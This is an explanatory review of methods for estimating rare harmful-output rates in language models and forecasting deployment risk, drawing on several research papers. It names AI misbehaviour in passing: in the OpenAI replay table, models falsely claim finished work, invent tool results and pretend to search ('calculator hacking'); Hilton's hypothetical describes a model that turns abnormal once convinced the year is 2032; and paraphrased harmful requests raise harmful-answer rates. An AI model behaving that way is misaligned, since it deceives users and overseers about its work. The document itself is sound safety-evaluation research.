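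AUROC measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The test supports using the method to find which prompts to sample more, but it doesn't show that a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 is accurate. Extrapolation can also magnify small errors. In the example above, measuring 2% instead of 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$ would change the prediction from 0.1% to 0.4%. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to importance sampling, because the developers drew outputs directly from the variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

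The method works for any pass-or-fail test. A tester could run a whole multi-turn attack against each blended model and extrapolate the attack's success rate without multiplying ratios over thousands of tokens.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

The methods above judge an output only once it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo instead shifts effort towards promising outputs while they are still being written. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to language models. They start from a target distribution

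$$\sigma(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\phi(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,\phi(y)$$

where $\phi$ scores complete outputs. If $\phi$ is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for the rest, the target is the zero-variance proposal $q^*$, and the normalising constant $Z$ is the bad-output probability.

The algorithm keeps $K$ partial outputs and extends each by one token at a time. A "twist function" $\psi_t$, which is a trained neural network, estimates how likely each partial output is to end up bad. At each step a partial output receives the weight

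$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(y_1, \dots, y_t)}{\psi_{t-1}(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

The program then draws $K$ partial outputs from the current ones in proportion to these weights, so it copies promising ones and drops others. At the last step, the true criterion $\phi$ replaces the twist function. To estimate $Z$, the program averages the weights at each step and multiplies these averages together.

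In the earlier three-token example, the bad-output probability was 0.055, of which outputs beginning with B contributed 0.028. With a perfect twist function and the original model as the proposal, the expected average weight at the first step is 0.055. After resampling, outputs that begin with B make up about 51% of the set (0.028 divided by 0.055) instead of 28%. The expected average weight at the second step is 1, so the product stays at 0.055. A poor twist function makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average because the last step uses the true criterion.

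In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small model trained to write children's stories, counting a story as bad if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Getting one such story by direct sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. They didn't know the true rate, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound on its logarithm and checked whether the two met. The bounds met eventually when the original model generated the tokens and the twist function only guided the resampling. When the twist function also shaped the choice of each token, they met with a sample orders of magnitude smaller. Resampling then made no visible difference, so most of the gain came from having learned a good proposal. (The same group later used learned proposals of this kind in training.)

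### Markov chains

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics. In place of a less safe model, they use a tilted version of the original distribution:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $s(y)$ is a score that is high for the outputs of interest and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt. To sample from it, a program takes an existing output, cuts it at a random point and lets the original model write a new ending. For outputs of fixed length with a uniformly chosen cut, it accepts the new version with probability

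$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda\left(s(y_{\text{new}}) - s(y_{\text{old}})\right)}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. Over many steps, the chain of outputs settles into the tilted distribution. The researchers run chains at several strengths and combine them with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which solves for all the unknown constants $Z(\lambda)$ together and then reweights every output back to the original distribution.

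The original model's probability cancels out of these weights. The program needs only the outputs and their scores, so the method can work through a provider's interface, as long as the model will continue a partial output.

Dorman and colleagues applied this to another small story model to estimate how often its 100-token continuations would be very hard to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length. With roughly 400 million tokens for each method, the chains reached values orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could, and gave much narrower relative intervals in the tails. However, doubling the chain length changed some of the estimates for the rarest values by nearly their full size. The researchers concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude.

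The chains depend on a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the bad behaviour. If the score is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for all others, it can't guide the chain until the chain reaches a bad output by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a reward model or an expert-designed measure as a smoother substitute. Yang and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with Angell's and Zhao's methods, which both use examples of bad outputs to build the proposal. Obtaining those examples can itself be a rare-event problem.

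### When the variant fails in other ways

All these methods can give badly wrong estimates if the proposal's failures differ in kind from the original's. Suppose the original gives openly dangerous instructions in 2 outputs per 100,000 and subtly harmful advice in 8 per 100,000, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The proposal gives dangerous instructions in half its outputs but subtly harmful advice in only 1 per 100,000.

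A set of 500 samples from the variant has a 99.5% chance of containing no subtly harmful advice. In that case, the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. If the dangerous instructions all have similar weights, the calculated relative error will be about 5%, so the result will look precise. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, one piece of subtly harmful advice appears, and its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.016, which is 160 times too high. The estimator is right on average, but almost no run comes close to the true rate. Logit Path Extrapolation would probably also give about 2 in 100,000, because subtly harmful advice stays too rare to measure anywhere along the path.

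Yang and colleagues train their proposal with a penalty for concentrating on a few kinds of bad output. They warn that evenness among the observed weights doesn't prove that the proposal covers unseen bad outputs.

A competing group, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), tested a similar problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used Angell's and Zhao's methods to build proposals for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples to estimate the rate at lower thresholds. They took the reference rates from about a million direct samples. The table gives bad outputs per 100,000 for one prompt.

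| Toxicity threshold | Direct reference | Angell's method | Zhao's method | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 28.5 |

Both older methods were accurate on average at the original threshold. At the lowest threshold they missed about 60% of the probability, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. This is a harsh test, since a tester could have rebuilt the proposals for the new threshold. But a tester who doesn't know every way a model fails is in a similar position.

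Single runs of both older methods were unreliable on another prompt, where the reference rate was 1.24 per 100,000. Across 40 runs with a budget of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 per 100,000 for Angell's method and 4.3 for Zhao's. The binomial formula gives about 2.9 for direct sampling with the same budget. Nearly half the proposals' outputs were bad, so a shortage of bad outputs can't explain most of this spread, which is probably due to a few very large weights.

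Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where Angell's method was off by 31% to 129% on three requests. This is weaker evidence against the method, because the steered proposal produced harmful outputs less often than the original model on two of the three requests. The comparison therefore hardly tested a variant that fails often.

Their own method, Weighted Ensemble, samples every token from the original model. It starts with many partial outputs of equal weight. At intervals it groups them by how likely they seem to turn out bad, gives each group about the same number of continuations, and divides the group's total weight among them. The estimate is the total weight of the outputs that end up bad. It is right on average however the outputs are grouped, and the original model can still produce kinds of failure that the grouping overlooks. The gains were modest.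 On the prompt with the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and one that grouped by toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

A few bad outputs from the original model are a good check on any proposal. Zhao and colleagues need one such output to compute their upper bound, which stays far above the lower bound if the proposal gives these outputs too little probability. In the example with two kinds of failure, 80% of the original model's bad outputs are subtly harmful advice, and each has a weight 200,000 times that of a dangerous instruction. A tester who calculated the weights of two or three bad outputs from the original model would almost certainly notice the mismatch. Finding each one by direct sampling takes about 10,000 samples if the bad-output rate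 is 1 in 10,000, and about a million if it is 1 in a million.

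## Tests of estimators where the true probability is known

When failures are rare, even 10,000 direct samples per request are too few to check whether an estimate is accurate. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using models small enough to run billions of times. They estimated the probability that a random input makes the model output a particular token at temperature 0, so the input is the only source of randomness.

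### The set-up

The models were transformers (the standard type of language model) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently. Of the eight input distributions, one produced hexadecimal digits, another produced English words in random order, and a third produced lists such as "A for American R for Return", with a random word after each letter.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often the model ranked each token highest. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. They developed their methods on four distributions and finalised them before trying the other four, which gave similar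 results.

Each method had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs. With that many direct samples, a tester would have a 48% chance of seeing a target with probability 1 in 100,000 at least once. For a target with probability 1 in a billion, the chance would be 0.007%.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs, with a proposal that makes the target token more common.

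Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position $i$, the new probability of token $x_i$ is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability, $T$ is a temperature, and $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much that token raises the target's logit. The estimate comes from the gradient of the logit, averaged over inputs drawn from the new distribution. Since the scores and the distribution depend on each other, the program starts with all scores at zero and updates both after each of 256 batches of 256 inputs. The final estimate is the average of the reweighted estimates from all the batches.

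ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. If the target appeared only when the last two input tokens were identical, no token at either position would look suspicious by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input $x$ by the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

The program samples from this distribution with a Markov chain, much as Dorman and colleagues do for outputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from a method for finding jailbreaks. They ran 32 chains in parallel and discarded the first third of each.

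If neither method draws an input that triggers the target, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods fit a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. It doesn't require finding an input that produces the target.

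Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records the target's logit minus the highest logit for each input. The target has the highest logit when this difference is zero. If the difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million of reaching it. In the experiments, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with constants fitted to the known answers.

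Normal distributions worked badly because, as Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits did not describe their tails. But he and Wu noticed that a normal distribution can be split into independent parts, and they kept that feature in Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD).

QLD starts with the final-layer activations for $n$ ordinary inputs. The program first whitens them, which means transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It then splits each activation vector into a part $a$ along one chosen direction and a part $b$ containing everything else. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, any observed $a$ could have occurred with any observed $b$, so $n$ inputs provide $n^2$ combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target comes out on top:

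$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ puts the target on top}\}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ were single numbers, the target ranked first when their sum exceeded 5, and three inputs gave the pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No pair sums to more than 5, so direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. QLD combines each $a$ with each $b$, and one of the nine combinations exceeds 5 (3 + 3 = 6), so its estimate is 1/9.

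With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but the program doesn't have to check each one. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that put the target on top form a single interval, so the program can sort the $a$ values and quickly count those in the interval.

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Wu and Hilton calculated that, for two normally distributed parts and a target with probability one in a billion, QLD would need about 32,000 inputs if both parts mattered equally, 100,000 if one mattered twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one mattered. They chose the direction of the shortest whitened activation vector that ranks the target first.

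Whitening makes the parts uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. Suppose $a$ is +10 or −10 with equal chance on 1% of inputs, $b$ is likewise +10 or −10 on a different 1%, and both are otherwise zero. The parts are uncorrelated, and their sum never exceeds 10. QLD treats them as independent, so it would estimate that the sum is 20 on one in 40,000 inputs.

### Scoring the estimates

Squared error is a poor measure for tiny probabilities. If the truth is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 3 in a million. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $P$ to the estimate $\hat{P}$:

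$$D(P, \hat{P}) = \frac{P}{\hat{P}} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - 1$$

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| Correct | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |

This is a proper scoring rule, so anyone unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting its expected value. The squared error of the logarithm lacks this property. If the truth is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, the expected value is about 1 in 200,000, but reporting 1 in 10 million gives the lowest expected squared log error.

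An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$. They chose the three constants for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, and scored each target with constants fitted to the other targets.

### Search did better than extrapolation

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives every target the same estimate, which is about the best direct sampling could do with this budget.

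| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Their explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The ranking also varied between distributions. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a lower loss than QLD on the lists of letters and words (0.55 against 2.39), but a higher loss on random Spanish words (2.19 against 1.77).

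None of the methods was very accurate. A loss of 1.48, measured after the correction, is equivalent to every estimate being 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

Giving QLD far more than 65,536 inputs improved its estimates, but their loss levelled off above that of the search methods. More inputs can fix an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so the remaining error must come mainly from treating them as independent. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, says that the search methods might also have done better with more advanced samplers, such as sequential Monte Carlo, which the team did not implement.

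### Why search could still fail

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation, because search fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Suppose a model computed SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and we wanted to know how often its output begins with 100 zeros. Finding such an input would be computationally infeasible, and gradients would not help. But if we treat the bits as random, we can calculate that the probability is $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$.

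Hilton gives a less artificial example, a model that behaves normally until its input convinces it that the year is 2032. A tester might never write a convincing enough input, but could randomise details such as the president's name so that a few inputs in the distribution would be convincing. An estimator that examined the model's internals might then find, say, three neurons that would together trigger the abnormal behaviour, without identifying an input that activates all three.

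This shows why a better method would be valuable, but QLD is not yet that method, because it uses only the final layer and its independence assumption can be wrong. The hash example is also easy because people already know that the output looks random. For a trained model, someone would have to discover which parts behave independently.

### Scoring without the answers

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the correction $ax^c + b$. Fitting its constants requires true probabilities for similar targets, which a tester of a new model would not have. They repeated the comparison with uncorrected estimates and a loss that stays finite at zero:

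$$B(P, \hat{P}) = \int_P^{\hat{P}} \frac{t - P}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. Multiplying the result by $P^{\alpha-2}$ makes the loss for a tenfold error about the same however rare the target is. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting $\alpha = 1.5$ penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, with a loss of about 3.0 for a tenfold error and 16 for a hundredfold error.

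They also introduced a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Collect final-layer activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, whiten them and model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one.
2. Take 2,000 of the activation vectors and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
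3. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors pass, discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every vector by 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the score reaches zero, then multiply the survival rates together.

If 40% survive each round, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The table gives average losses for the two settings of $\alpha$ (lower is better).

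| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting was best on two models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD was best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, while splitting is closer to the true probability on average but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD, and someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

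The search methods came last in both settings, although they led in Wu and Hilton's comparison. They often returned zero, and with the chosen values of $\varepsilon$, a zero for a target with probability 1 in 10 million receives a penalty of about 330 when $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 300,000 when $\alpha = 2$. Parulekar and Liu's scores measure how far a tester could trust the raw estimates, whereas Wu and Hilton's measure how informative the estimates are after a correction based on known answers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

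### How reliable the comparison is

The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently in the equal-penalty setting. On the 2-layer and 4-layer models, splitting did better for targets rarer than about 1 in 2 million, and QLD did better for more common ones.

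The methods didn't use equal amounts of computation either. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods.

Agreement between repeated runs was a poor guide to accuracy. Five runs of splitting on the same target typically differed by less than about 25%, but the standard deviation of the error across targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution.

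Much of the error seems to come from the distribution fitted in the first step. In a test with 12 targets and hexadecimal inputs, the usual Student-t distribution gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a normal distribution gave 11 such estimates. The random steps can also reach activations that no real input would produce, and QLD has the same problem.

### Estimates with no samples at all

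The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. (The first author is a different Wu.) Their algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the input distribution, plus higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running the network on any input.

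One test was to estimate the probability that a value in the last hidden layer of a network with four hidden layers exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, the relative error stayed below 30% even at probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000. At that probability, direct sampling with the same budget would nearly always return zero.

The algorithm depends on the weights being random. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. Depth is a problem even without training, and the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in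 prizes for better algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

### From single tokens to whole outputs

This set-up can also cover sampling at a higher temperature. Hilton points out that a tester can treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input. The event can also be more complicated than a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest giving the model's output to a second language model and defining the event as that model ending its answer with "YES".

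The input distributions are a more practical limitation. Random strings of words are very different from real prompts, and ITGIS works only if the tokens are independent. Wu and Hilton suggest that MHIS could use inputs from a separate generative model. QLD, GLD and splitting need only a sample of inputs, so a tester could apply them to recorded user prompts. But nobody has shown that their fitted distributions would be accurate for those prompts.

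Probabilities are harder still to estimate for whole outputs. QLD and splitting both rely on the fact that, for a single token, the final-layer activations determine exactly whether the target has the highest logit. A 100-token answer involves a new activation vector at every token, and no single vector determines whether a judge will call the answer harmful. Single-token events also matter less in practice, because a developer could block the token.

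The target token's logit also shows how close any input is to producing that token, so search methods and splitting can both use the logit as a guide. Harmful answers have no readily available score like this. The ideal score would be the probability that a partial output ends up bad, but Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this equals the probability the tester is trying to estimate.

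## From a test set to deployment

A developer can estimate the bad-output probability of every query in a test set, but users may send thousands or millions of times as many queries after release. Some of those will probably be riskier than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst will be by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries. Developers who keep records of real use can also replay old conversations with a new model, then compare the results with the model's actual traffic after release.

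### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose that $n$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ arrive in deployment. Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest bad-output probability among the queries, $\max_i P_{\text{bad}}(x_i)$. It matters most when someone who finds the most effective query can keep resending it.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose bad-output probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.5. It counts only queries that produce bad outputs routinely.
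- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, $1 - \prod_i \left(1 - P_{\text{bad}}(x_i)\right)$.

These three measures can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has a bad-output probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.00001 and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast all three by estimating how the highest bad-output probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the threshold that the bad-output probability exceeds for only one query in $n$. They use $Q_p(n)$ as the forecast of worst-query risk over $n$ queries.

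### A line through the ten riskiest queries

The method first turns each query's bad-output probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. If the family is the Gumbel, then for high scores

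$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. In a test set of $m$ queries, about $k/m$ of the queries score at least as high as the $k$-th highest. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores.

To extrapolate, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints $\log n - b$ in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

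$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}, \qquad -\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

so the negative logarithm of the probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives a bad-output probability of 1 in 1,000,000 for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. The scores for these probabilities are −2.626 and −2.220, so $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log Q_p$ by 1.5.

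| Queries in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 |

With the sign as printed in the paper, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.996 instead of 0.017.

The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 2.6 million would have a bad-output probability above 10%. The aggregate risk over 100,000 queries would be about 12%. This is seven times the forecast risk from the worst query, because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

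Small changes in the line have a large effect on the forecast. If the probability at the top 0.1% were 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000, with the other point unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 6.4%. The Gumbel family is also an assumption. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the average loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computation. If no query could push the probability above some ceiling, the true curve would flatten and the line would overestimate the risk.

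### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each query was to elicit one specified sentence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum probability.

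The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The alternative, a log-normal fit that uses the scores of all the test queries and assumes they follow a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. As in Wu and Hilton's experiments, a curve fitted to the bulk of the data described the tail badly.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The paper's introduction gives 86%, but only for misuse forecasts that extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000.

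Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal fit.

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Even a perfectly known $Q_p(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds a level that each query has a 1-in-$n$ chance of exceeding. Jones and colleagues instead say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The line's 34% is below both figures, so the fitted lines tended to be too high, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

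Forecasts of the other measures were also more accurate than the log-normal fit. For behaviour frequency, the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. However, this test used the probability of a single keyword, given the words before it, because whole sentences were too improbable to cross the thresholds. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries, the error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

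A more realistic test counted any output that contained the keyword. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and forecast the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. However, outputs containing the keyword were common, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

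The forecasts can also guide red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. One experiment tested whether they could predict which of two models would write more effective attack queries on the same computing budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

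All these tests drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Real users may change their queries after seeing how the model responds, and a more capable model may attract new uses. The tests also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this extends the line only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and the effect of any error in its slope would grow with each one.

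### The same request in other words

A user's choice of words can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok 3 to paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated the bad-output probabilities by importance sampling from a steered model.

Many of the rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One of the milder requests asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 in 10 million. The riskiest rewrite, which asked for "strategies" and replaced "because of" with "on account of", raised the estimate ten-thousandfold, to 1.4 in 1,000.

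Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, and an importance-sampling estimate as low as 1.4 in 10 million may have missed some kinds of harmful answer. But the researchers also sampled 100 outputs directly for each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the riskiest rewrite, and confirmed that the rewrites were much more dangerous.

| Model | Original requests with a harmful output | Riskiest rewrites with a harmful output |
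|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A test with one wording per request can therefore miss much of the risk, however precisely it measures that wording.

Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the worst-query risk for unseen rewrites. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a bad-output probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

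$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment, and they report that predictions from the test set closely matched the results in the simulated deployment.

This task was easier than Jones and colleagues' in two ways. First, the formula uses the observed distribution without extending its tail, so if no test query exceeds a threshold, the forecast is zero even for a billion queries. Second, the random split put rewrites of the same request on both sides. Each request had 25 rewrites, so almost every request had at least one in the test set, and the result covers new wordings of familiar requests. Testing the method on new requests would require keeping all the rewrites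 of a request on the same side.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can use real queries instead of inventing test queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, decides whether the reply falls into any of 20 categories of bad behaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the same judge measures the actual rate in its real conversations.

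In the main test, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. It then checked the forecast against about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The table gives bad replies per 100,000 for half of the categories.

| Category | Forecast | Measured | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
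| Claims to have finished work it hasn't | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

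The method correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast.

Counting noise explains some of the smaller errors, but not the error for calculator hacking. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 is based on two or three bad replies in about 200,000 conversations. At the measured rate, the same number of conversations would contain about 70.

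Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still didn't match production. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

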